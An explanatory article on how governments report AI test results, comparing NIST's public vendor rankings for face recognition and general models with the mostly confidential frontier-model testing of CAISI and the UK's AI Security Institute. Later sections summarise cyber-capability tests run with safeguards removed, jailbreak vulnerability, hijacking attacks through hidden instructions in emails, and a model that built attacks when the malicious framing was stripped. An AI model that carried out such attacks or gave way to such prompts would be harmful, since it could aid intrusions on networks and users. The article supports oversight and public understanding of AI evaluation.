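# Public vendor rankings versus confidential reporting in government AI testing

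## What choices does a government make when it reports an AI test?

In government AI testing, a public body measures what AI products can do, such as how accurately a program recognises faces or whether a model could break into a company's network. Officials must then decide who else will learn the results. A named ranking publishes results that identify every participant and let readers put them in order. Under confidential reporting, the testers give their findings only to the developer and to government officials.

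Public test results are normal in some industries. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside into walls and publishes the data, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). For AI, a single US government agency publishes some test results and withholds others.

### The testers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department, has long published results for face recognition software under the makers' names, in a programme now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests general AI models on data that their developers never see. Under the rules in its *AITE Overview*, NIST posts results for every system submitted and names the organisation behind it.

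NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute. It makes voluntary agreements with AI companies and tests their models for abilities that could threaten national security, mainly in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre took the name in that title in 2026, but it signed its current agreements as CAISI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

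The British government launched the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It tests AI models before and after release. It is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and leaves the decision to release with the developer (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

CAISI and UK AISI concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, or close to it. The glossary in RUSI (2026), from a British defence and security think tank, lists GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples, though any such list goes out of date within months. A pre-deployment test is one done before the developer releases the model. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements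 by May 2026, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

### The choices

A government must decide who receives the results of an AI test. Confidential results are rarely shared only between the tester and the developer. Evaluators from across the US government may take part in CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through a task force of specialists from several agencies. In Britain, findings feed into work with AI companies and with "national security partners and international counterparts", according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

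Even the developer may not see the results of a confidential test. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which calls for a classified process to measure the hacking ability of AI models. Officials are to share those assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which does not guarantee that either group will receive them. The officials who have access can also change. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Confidential results are withheld from the public, but how many people in government see them depends on the scheme.

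A tester also chooses whether to publish a vendor's score under the vendor's name, under an alias, or without a name. It can make different choices for different participants in the same document. In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The text of NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi's scores by name and compares them with averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", without naming those models.

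To rank vendors publicly, a government must name them and make their results comparable, which requires the same data, the same measure and much the same conditions for everyone. A sister programme of NIST's FRTE tests software that estimates a person's age from a photograph. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, reported on 22 algorithms from 16 developers. Because all the algorithms had worked on the same pictures, NIST could say that a product from Innovatrics now had the lowest average error and that Idemia, the leader in August 2024, had slipped to third.

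Frontier test results are harder to compare. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests could be run, so Kimi's overall hacking score is based on one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), while the other models' scores are based on several. The testers therefore gave Kimi a wider margin of error. Confidential results can also be compared, since an official with private reports on five models, all tested in the same way, can rank them.

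A government chooses how much detail to publish, from a bare pass mark to the full set of test questions. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* lists each developer's accuracy on several kinds of photograph but does not describe how the algorithms work, because NIST receives them as sealed software. UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and it aims to publish only a selection of its results. It has also pooled two years of testing into a public report on where the technology is heading, without scoring each product.

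A government chooses when to report a result, and the timing affects how useful it is. A finding that reaches the developer before release can lead to a fix, whereas buyers have little use for a score until they can buy the model. The June executive order provides for government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for such tests by early August. The Kimi K3 assessment came out a week after the model's release, but four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download it.

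Finally, a government decides whether vendors may withdraw from a test or edit the report. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, weak results disappear and the published list makes the field look better than it is. Editing raises a similar concern, although a developer can have a fair reason to want a trade secret removed. Vendors can also publish some of the findings themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published part of their joint work with the UK's AI Security Institute, as the institute describes in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

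The table compares the FRTE with a CAISI pre-deployment test on these choices. The FRTE column draws on NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), which uses the programme's old name. NIST kept the same participation procedures when it renamed the programme, according to its web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, since updated). The CAISI column describes the usual case, but there are exceptions. For example, CAISI made public a joint pre-deployment test with the British institute when it still had its original name.

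| Choice | FRTE | CAISI pre-deployment test |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the result | The vendor and the public | The developer and government officials, sometimes from several agencies |
| Whether the vendor has a public name beside its score | Always; NIST accepts no anonymous entries | Not normally |
| Whether results are comparable across vendors | Yes, for any reader | Not for the public; officials may be able to compare |
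| How much detail comes out | Error rates for each algorithm, by type of photograph | Little in public; some testing may take place in classified settings |
| When | After testing, with regular updates | To the developer and officials, around the time of testing; no set date for the public |
| Whether the vendor can withdraw or edit | It can withdraw only before NIST receives the software, and has no right to edit | It takes part by voluntary agreement; there is usually no public score to withdraw |

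In June 2026 the press reported that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to allow publication of the research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). By November ABC News was reporting that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

The centre's publication list at NIST includes guidance documents from after June and assessments of three models from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The Kimi K3 assessment includes American developers as a point of comparison, but none of the three has an American model as its subject.

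### What the score measures

The two practices report different kinds of information because the tests measure different things.

A central measure in the FRTE is the false non-match rate, the share of cases in which the software fails to recognize that two photographs show the same person. Border agencies buying software want a low rate and vendors compete to lower it, so a ranking by this rate is easy to interpret. After the American company ROC entered a new algorithm in early 2026, the trade publication Biometric Update reported that the algorithm had the fourth-lowest rate on police mugshots and that its weakest placing in any category was 14th.

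A frontier test may instead produce a dangerous-capability score, which measures how well a model does something harmful. In one test, CAISI and UK AISI had Kimi K3 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the victim's machine, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

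Whether 28.5 is a better result than 17 depends on who is reading it. A security firm looking for holes in its clients' networks may well prefer the higher score. The people who run a hospital's computers may be less pleased with it, and an intelligence agency could hold both views at once.

The testers ran the closed American models with safeguards switched off. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and the versions on sale have them on. The scores therefore show what the models can do, which can be much more than an ordinary customer could get from them. (Kimi's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.) A model's capability and the strength of its safeguards are separate findings, and a government could publish one and withhold the other. Face recognition testing has a smaller gap between what is tested and what is sold, since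 NIST accepts prototypes that are not on the market.

A test's subject partly explains why NIST handles results in two ways. AITE, its new ranking of named general models, opened with three tasks: reading measurements from tiny quantum devices, checking images of human genetic variants, and spotting emergencies in camera footage. A high score on any of these means only that a model is more useful. But the subject cannot be the whole explanation. In the same month that AITE opened, CAISI published the Kimi K3 assessment, which measured a model's hacking ability and named the company behind it.

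Arguments over which test results to publish draw partly on the idea of market discipline, the pressure on a vendor when buyers and investors act on what they know of its product. Market discipline needs an audience outside government, and some of NIST's tests are designed for one. Hanaoka described the age-estimation test as a resource for purchasers and policy makers as well as developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, says on its website that its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

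An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. The Kimi K3 assessment reports that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it initial access. This is useful to firms with such networks and to people who want to attack them.

Capability advertising is the use of a high score on a dangerous capability, such as breaking into networks, to sell or promote a model. Vendors already advertise their results in government tests of harmless capabilities. In August 2026, the French company Idemia Public Security publicised its first places in the FRTE, NIST's face recognition evaluation (SecurityWorldMarket, *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results*, 2026). NIST permits this if the vendor states that the results are not an endorsement.

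## How does NIST test products and publish results under vendors' names?

The FRTE has several tracks. In the 1:1 track, software compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person, as an automatic passport gate does. In the 1:N track, it searches a large collection of photographs for a match to one face. A developer signs an agreement for each track it enters. The 1:N terms are in NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021).

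### From application to published score

Two people normally sign the paperwork for the developer, one with the authority to commit the organisation and one who knows the software in detail. They post it with their business cards to NIST's campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland. NIST rejects applications from Gmail and similar addresses. It also expects the organisation to have a "non-trivial web presence", according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* by NIST's Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019). These checks matter because NIST will later publish the organisation's name beside a score. Entry can be free and open to developers worldwide, as in the video track covered by NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*.

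The developer sends a compiled library, software already translated into machine instructions, so NIST can run it without seeing the source code. Under a fixed naming pattern, a company called Acme would name its first 1:1 entry libfrvt_11_acme_000.so and raise the number by one for each later version. NIST attaches the company name and the number to the public results, as Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2023) warn developers in *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)*. For example, the ROC algorithm that came fourth on mugshots in early 2026 appears in the results as ROC_020.

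Before sending the library, the developer runs it on a set of validation images and records the output. NIST then runs it on the same images and checks that the output matches. This confirms that the software works the same way on NIST's machines, but it does not measure accuracy, and the validation images need not resemble those in the real test. The developer also encrypts the package and signs it with a digital key it identified on the agreement. NIST refuses packages signed with any other key, which makes it hard for an outsider to enter software in a company's name.

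NIST tests software on its own cluster of Linux computers. Software normally has to complete validation and then a speed test before it reaches the full evaluation. In the 1:1 track, the median time to process a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels must be under 1.5 seconds on one processor core, and comparing two processed faces must take under a tenth of a millisecond. If the software is too slow or crashes, NIST emails the developer and asks for a repaired version. It does not post results for software that is too slow, but it reserves the right to disclose that it received the software and that the software could not finish. A vendor therefore cannot hide poor accuracy, but the public may never learn that its software failed to run at all.

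The library must not contact a server or read anything beyond the computer's main memory, unless NIST's specification allows it. A connection could let the software send the test images to its maker. If NIST catches an attempt, it stops all of the organisation's tests, deletes the organisation's reports, and may make the violation public.

In the full evaluation, the software turns each photograph into a template, a compact description of the face in whatever format the developer prefers. It then compares pairs of templates and gives each pair a similarity score. NIST knows which photographs show the same person, so it can count the mistakes. NIST forbids the software from learning from the photographs during the test because agencies almost always use an algorithm exactly as the vendor delivered it.

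The photographs are sequestered data, which participants never see, so that they cannot tune their products to the test. NIST tells developers what kinds of pictures to expect and refers them to public samples of some of these, including mugshots. It does not review their products' mistakes with them. In another evaluation, NIST tells developers it cannot provide examples of the images on which their code failed.

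After testing, NIST notifies the developer's contacts of the results and publishes them on its website. The 2021 agreement sets no period for the vendor to comment or object before publication. NIST reissues the full report each time a new algorithm completes the test, so older algorithms appear alongside their latest competitors. The reports also cover speed, memory use and template size, and break down errors by image type and population group.

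### The four-month limit

A developer may enter one algorithm every four calendar months in the 1:1 and 1:N tracks, according to NIST. Grother and colleagues say the limit is meant to save computing time and to slow the rate at which developers can tune their software to the test data.

Developers can still tune their algorithms to the hidden images to some extent, because every score reveals a little about them. A developer that could submit 50 slightly different versions of its algorithm in a week could keep the one with the best score, but part of that version's lead would be luck with these particular photographs. The lead would shrink when a border agency used the software on its own travellers. With a four-month wait between entries, trying all 50 versions would take more than 16 years.

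A patient developer can still learn from repeated entries which changes raise its score. If ROC has followed the numbering rule, ROC_020 is its 21st library, so the company has had many chances to do this. New test data can offset this advantage. When NIST obtains a new set of photographs, it runs each developer's two most recent algorithms on them, and no developer has had a chance to tune its algorithms to those photographs.

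### What the vendor agrees to

Four clauses of the agreement make the ranking a public one:

- Clause 1.2 is the ban on anonymous entry.
- Under clause 4.1, NIST publishes all the results it obtains, with the organisation's name, so a vendor cannot release its mugshot score and keep its border score private.
- Clause 4.3 requires a vendor that uses its published results to add NIST's no-endorsement sentence and the programme's web address.
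- Clause 5.6 sets the deadline for withdrawal. A vendor that pulls out before NIST receives its software leaves no trace in the reports.

The deadline in clause 5.6 stops a vendor from withdrawing after a bad score. The vendor can still test its software on its own photographs first and decide not to enter if the results are poor. The ranking therefore covers companies willing to risk a public score, and a buyer cannot tell whether a missing company expected to do badly or had some other reason for not applying.

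A poor result can also become less visible over time. Under the 2019 rules, NIST's main results pages show only a developer's two newest algorithms. With four months between entries, a vendor could push a weak algorithm off those pages in eight months by submitting two more. NIST keeps the old reports in a public archive. The rule can also hurt a vendor whose older algorithm was better than the two that replaced it.

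By signing, vendors also give up the right to bring claims over the test against NIST's staff or any US government agency. They get no special consideration for future contracts in return.

Under clause 2.8, NIST must protect a developer's software as proprietary information, with at least the care it takes over its own confidential material, and cannot give it to a third party without the developer's written permission. NIST may use the software only for the agreed test and to repeat earlier tests if errors are found. It publishes the scores but not the software or the test images, so readers can compare vendors but cannot rerun the test. They have to rely on NIST to have chosen suitable photographs and labelled them correctly.

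### Two kinds of error

The false non-match rate measures how often face recognition software misses a true match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people in which the software reports a match. Because the software can make both kinds of error, a single percentage cannot express an algorithm's accuracy, as Patrick Grother of NIST explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018).

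The false match rate and the false non-match rate both depend on a threshold, the similarity score above which the software declares a match. A higher threshold stops more impostors but also turns away more genuine users. Software that accepted everybody would have a false non-match rate of zero but would stop no impostors. NIST therefore compares algorithms' false non-match rates at the same false match rate.

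Iris ID is a useful example because its result was unremarkable. It first entered the 1:1 track in March 2026, and its best placing was 112th among more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. That placing was on pairs of photographs from border crossings, where it had a false non-match rate of 0.0108 at a false match rate of one in a million.

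If 10,000 travellers a day showed their own passports at an airport's automatic gates, and the gates compared photographs like those in the test, the expected number of false rejections would be 10,000 × 0.0108, or 108 a day. Border officers would have to check those 108 people themselves.

Now suppose that 100 people a day try to get through on a randomly chosen stranger's passport. At a false match rate of one in a million, the gates would let one of them through about every 27 years. (Real impostors would do better than this, since they can look for a passport whose owner resembles them.)

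How much each error matters depends on the use. Grother gave the example of unlocking a phone, where a false non-match usually means the owner has to try again, while a false match lets someone else unlock it. An airport has to weigh the length of its queues against the harm one impostor could do.

### Why one vendor has several ranks

NIST reports 1:1 results for six kinds of comparison, according to Neurotechnology, a participating vendor. ROC_020 ranked fourth on mugshots, fifth when both pictures came from border crossings, and in the top ten for mugshots taken at least 12 years apart. Its lowest rank was 14th, in a category where the head is turned by 45 degrees or more.

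These categories are difficult for different reasons. Developers train their algorithms on their own collections of photographs, so an algorithm that handles ageing well may have been trained on few faces seen from the side, which would probably lower its rank in that category.

Some border and kiosk pictures contain more than one face. The software may then produce a template for each face it finds, and NIST uses the highest similarity score among all possible pairs. An algorithm that overlooks the traveller's face will fail to match the traveller, however good it is at comparing faces. A bystander who resembles the person in the other photograph can cause a false match.

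A buyer should therefore start with the category closest to its use. For a police force that searches old mugshots, the results on pictures taken 12 years apart are more useful than a vendor's best ranking in another category.

### What a rank leaves out

Clause 2.5 allows prototypes, provided they are stable and meet NIST's specification. A vendor can enter a research version that it never sells, or one that needs more computing power than its customers' cameras have. A buyer can use the version number to ask whether the product on offer contains the algorithm that NIST tested.

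The difference between neighbouring ranks may also be trivial. An algorithm with a false non-match rate of 0.0107 would rank above Iris ID's, at 0.0108, but would save officers at the imaginary airport only one check a day. Several algorithms could fall within that gap, so a company could climb several places with no noticeable effect on travellers.

An algorithm's score also depends partly on which photographs happen to be in the test. In a test of only 10,000 genuine comparisons, an algorithm with a true error rate of 1.08% would usually make between 88 and 128 errors. A larger test reduces this variation, but two algorithms with almost equal scores can still swap ranks when the photographs change.

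An algorithm's rank can fall without any change to the software if better competitors enter. Rankings may also change with the threshold, so an algorithm that leads when the user tolerates one false match in a million can trail at one in a thousand. The error rates in NIST's reports are more useful to a buyer than the ranks because they show how large the differences are.

### AITE, the new ranking for general models

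AITE's first three tests are for vision language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Hidden test data is especially valuable for these models because they learn from enormous collections of text and images, which may include public tests and their answers. A model that has already seen a test can get a high score more from memory than from ability.

NIST's (2026) road map describes two kinds of participant in the programme. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data. Data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and receive measurements of how well leading models perform on that task. A hospital or laboratory could in principle find out which models can do its work without releasing its records to the models' developers.

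On the public leaderboard, NIST plans to print a measure of uncertainty beside each named model's scores. NIST protects the submitted models and data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for unclassified material that still needs safeguarding, according to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. As in the FRTE, the scores are public but the products are kept private.

The first test concerns quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons. NIST (2026) shows the model 641 images of measurements from these devices and asks for the probability that each image shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot. The score is the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between each probability and the correct value. Four experts checked the correct values.

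In the second test, the model receives 10,000 images of DNA sequencing data, each with a written list of genetic variants, and must decide whether the whole list is correct. NIST (2026) deliberately chose difficult regions of the genome. The score is the average of two error rates, one for accepting incorrect lists and one for rejecting correct lists.

In the third test, the model must classify 3,000 sets of three video frames by whether they show a public safety emergency. The frames come from scripted videos, mostly filmed at a distance. NIST (2026) weighted a false alarm 20 times as heavily as a missed emergency, and assumed that an emergency occurs in 1% of cases. A fire chief might well choose different weights, which could change the models' ranking.

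AITE opened with results from a single model. The table gives the model's scores from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, with 95% confidence intervals, beside the score of a simple program that ignores the images. Lower scores are better in all three tests.

| Test | Score of the model | Score of a program that ignores the images |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | At most 0.22, by always giving each state a probability of one third |
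| Genetic variants | 0.5606 (0.5492 to 0.5721) | 0.5, by always giving the same answer |
| Public safety | 0.0688 (0.0309 to 0.104) | 1 on the normalised scale or 0.01 on the raw scale, by always answering no |

The figures in the last column follow from NIST's formulas. In the quantum test, if the correct answer is certainly "single dot", a program that answers one third for every state is wrong by two thirds on that state and by one third on each of the other two. The squares of those errors average 2/9, or about 0.22, and the result is lower if the correct answer is itself uncertain. In the genetic test, a program that calls every list correct accepts all the incorrect lists and rejects none of the correct ones, so its average error rate is 0.5.

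On both tests, the model did worse than a program that doesn't use the pictures, by more than the stated uncertainty. A reader who saw only 0.27 and 0.5606 could easily miss this. A leaderboard for non-specialists would be clearer if it printed that program's score next to the model's.

The public safety score of 0.0688 is harder to interpret because the results table labels it only as a "Detection Cost Function Value", which could mean a raw or a normalised cost. NIST's specification normalises the raw cost by dividing it by the cost of always answering no, which is the best strategy that ignores the images. A score of 0.0688 is very good if it is normalised, but worse than always answering no if it is raw. The specification makes the normalised cost the final measure, which suggests that the score is normalised.

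The first model in the ranking appears as "Example Model 1". NIST describes it as an open-source model from autumn 2025 but does not name its developer, although the ranking is designed to name participants. In mid-August 2026, after the evaluation period had started, it was still the only model on the results page, so there was not yet anything to rank.

NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases. In the current phase, it will accept a very limited number of additional tests and models while it works out its procedures. It will accept a small number in the second phase and a large number in the third, then grow continuously in the fourth. The road map gives no dates, and the timing depends on NIST's capacity and how many organisations want to take part. NIST eventually aims for hundreds of tasks and fully automated testing.

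For now, NIST cautions against expecting a model's results on these tasks to carry over to other data and tasks. For example, a model's skill at reading quantum measurements is weak evidence about how it would handle an insurance claim. All three tests measure how accurately a model interprets images, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* described the programme as "focused on AI model safety analysis".

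## Who sees the results of US tests of frontier models?

A developer that enters AITE accepts a public score. But CAISI, which is part of the same agency, tests the leading American models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and it shares most of what it learns only with those developers and other parts of the government.

### The agreements

CAISI made its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 a spokesperson said both were "ongoing" under updated memorandums of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Such a memorandum usually records what two parties intend to do and is harder to enforce than a contract.

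On 5 May 2026 NIST announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the AI Action Plan, the administration's main statement of AI policy, and instructions from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Lutnick had also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

The agreements allow CAISI to test a model before and after its public release and to do other research with the developer. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testers need to know whether a model that refuses to write an attack on a computer network could write one without those safeguards.

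CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that CAISI tested American models in the summer of 2026 without their system-level safeguards, the filters that a developer puts around a model to catch harmful requests. CAISI left the model-level safeguards in place, meaning the model's trained tendency to refuse. A score from such a test can still be too low, since the model may refuse part of the task.

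The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where evaluators could use secret knowledge of weapons or of foreign hackers' methods. But a finding from such a test may itself be classified, in which case only the developer's employees with a security clearance can read it.

CAISI convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which is made up of the specialists from other agencies who give feedback on the tests. Evaluators from those agencies who join a test see its results in real time.

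### From the tester to the public

Suppose CAISI finds that an unreleased model can take over the control computers of a water company. The developer needs to know while it can still strengthen the safeguards or delay the release. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements, which let CAISI report the problem but give it no power to order a repair.

The specialists on the taskforce may also hear of the finding and pass it on to the agencies that protect water systems. Government buyers might see test results too. CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI products at the point of purchase. NIST lists the memorandum among CAISI's news items but doesn't say whether buyers will see results from pre-deployment tests.

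Neither the water company nor the public sees the results unless someone chooses to publish them. When results are published, they usually appear in the developer's own model report, often called a system card, which the large developers issue when they release a model. The report may include a paragraph on what government testers did.

The developer writes and publishes that report, so it decides what to include unless an unpublished term of its agreement limits that choice. NIST's May announcement mentions no duty to publish CAISI's findings and no right for CAISI to approve the wording. Under the public terms, a developer could publish a reassuring result and leave out a worrying one, but secrecy law bars it from publishing classified findings.

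A statement in a model report that CAISI tested the model is decent evidence that a test took place. It is much weaker evidence about the result, because readers have no account from CAISI to compare it with.

NIST's figure of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 counts tests that CAISI had completed, not reports it had published. By that date, NIST's news list for the centre included reports on Chinese models from three occasions and a joint pre-deployment test with the British institute from the centre's early days. One report can cover several models, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but most of the evaluations have no public report.

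### What CAISI has published

CAISI published its first report on a Chinese developer, DeepSeek, on 30 September 2025. DeepSeek's cheap and capable models had spread quickly that year. CAISI compared three of them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The American models scored higher on nearly all of the benchmarks, with the largest leads in software engineering and hacking.

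CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than the American models, were far more vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), and repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warned app developers and consumers as well as officials, so the agency clearly meant the report for buyers.

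NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, lists the scores of Kimi, an earlier model from Moonshot, beside those of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the tasks, Opus 4 solved 46.9% and Kimi 40%. On one of the two mathematics tests, Kimi scored slightly higher than GPT-5, 93.1% to 91.8%. CAISI also found that Kimi had a tenth as many downloads a month after release as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age.

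NIST's report of 1 May 2026, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, gives the fullest account of CAISI's method. V4 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, as CAISI did. To check that it had set the model up properly, CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests and got the same result.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine them it borrowed a technique from school examinations, item response theory, which treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

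pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is one half. A model earns a high ability by solving tasks that other models fail, and CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight.

CAISI reported ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 13, so on a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

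CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models and roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of only two months. The two estimates differed largely because of the choice of tests. V4 came within a few points of GPT-5.5 on the public science and mathematics benchmarks, but it scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

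CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good answer to the charge that each side picked the tests that suited it. DeepSeek also could not have trained on CAISI's private test, because its data was sequestered. However, nobody outside CAISI can check that test, and the size of the lag depends on giving hacking as much weight as mathematics. A company that wants a model for physics homework would find V4 much closer to the frontier than the eight-month figure suggests.

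The reports do not always favor American products. CAISI called DeepSeek's models expensive in 2025, but it later found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs.

CAISI finished its next report, on GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, on 8 July 2026. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a summary page, dates the release to 17 July, more than five weeks after the press reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. It contains the most detailed hacking scores for named American models in the series:

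| Model | Developer | ExploitBench (attacks on Chrome's code engine) | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 21.4% | 39.3% |

This is a small ranking of named models on a dangerous capability, in a report about something else. Mythos Preview leads clearly on the first test. Each score on the second has a standard error of almost three points, so GPT-5.5's lead of less than five points could be due to chance.

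CAISI tested safeguards separately, this time with the American models set up as customers get them. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks, without the malicious framing, it never refused. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did. On the other hand, none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. (In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document to take control of a model that is working for its user.)

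The assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed six days later, but its text does not name the American models. It also does not name four publicly released models that had completed the simulated attack on a corporate network. The two most capable had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, while Kimi succeeded in one. NIST gives no reason for leaving out the names. The British institute co-wrote the assessment and may have had its own rules on naming models, or someone may have objected to the table in the GLM-5.2 report.

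CAISI has since assessed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August.

### Why the Chinese models have their own reports

Part of the explanation is that CAISI can test an unreleased American model only if the developer provides it. CAISI didn't need permission from Z.ai or DeepSeek to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, because it downloaded them from a public website and ran them on its own servers. An American developer that disliked the publicity could refuse to provide its next model, and the government would then be unable to test that model before release.

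Whether a model has been released also affects how much a report reveals. Once anyone can download a model, hackers can find out for themselves what it does, and network defenders also benefit from knowing. A report on an unreleased model could reveal details that competitors and attackers cannot yet find by examining the model themselves.

But these reasons do not apply to American models already on sale. CAISI could have written a report on GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, since it had already tested both and published their scores. Limited access did not always prevent disclosure either. The GLM-5.2 report includes Mythos Preview's hacking scores, even though, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Anthropic had at first given Mythos only to selected companies and organisations that were looking for security holes.

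The remaining explanation is competition with China. NIST says the agreements help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", and CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM-5.2 all compare the Chinese models with American ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss offers a rough test of this explanation. The model is American and open-weight, so CAISI could have examined it without permission, and CAISI did publish its scores in the Kimi K2 report. But NIST's list includes no separate report on gpt-oss, which suggests that CAISI doesn't report on a model just because its weights are open.

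One missing report is weak evidence, and CAISI may simply have thought gpt-oss less interesting. Still, the pattern fits a mission to measure foreign rivals against American models better than a policy of reporting on any model the public can download. CAISI doesn't report on unreleased models because it needs permission, and its mission probably explains why released American models appear in its reports only for comparison.

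### The June order and the halt

CAISI was the government's main tester of frontier models until 2 June 2026, when an executive order gave a central part of the work to others. The order told agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for hacking ability within 60 days and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting White House and defence officials (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a summary for the law firm Skadden).

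The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share responsibility for developing the process, according to a letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026). The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is not among them. The NSA director also decides when to share an assessment with developers and researchers.

A finding can therefore bypass CAISI. If a model crosses the threshold, its developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days, with protections for trade secrets and against leaks. An earlier draft of the order reportedly set the period at 90 days. The developer then makes a limited release to "trusted partners" that it chooses together with the government. These partners, which might include a rural hospital or a local utility, may use the model before the public does, but the order does not entitle them to the test results.

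The order explicitly does not create a licence or mandatory approval. Levi and colleagues still advise developers to look into security clearances for their staff, because a company without them might be unable to discuss its own model's results with the people who ran the tests.

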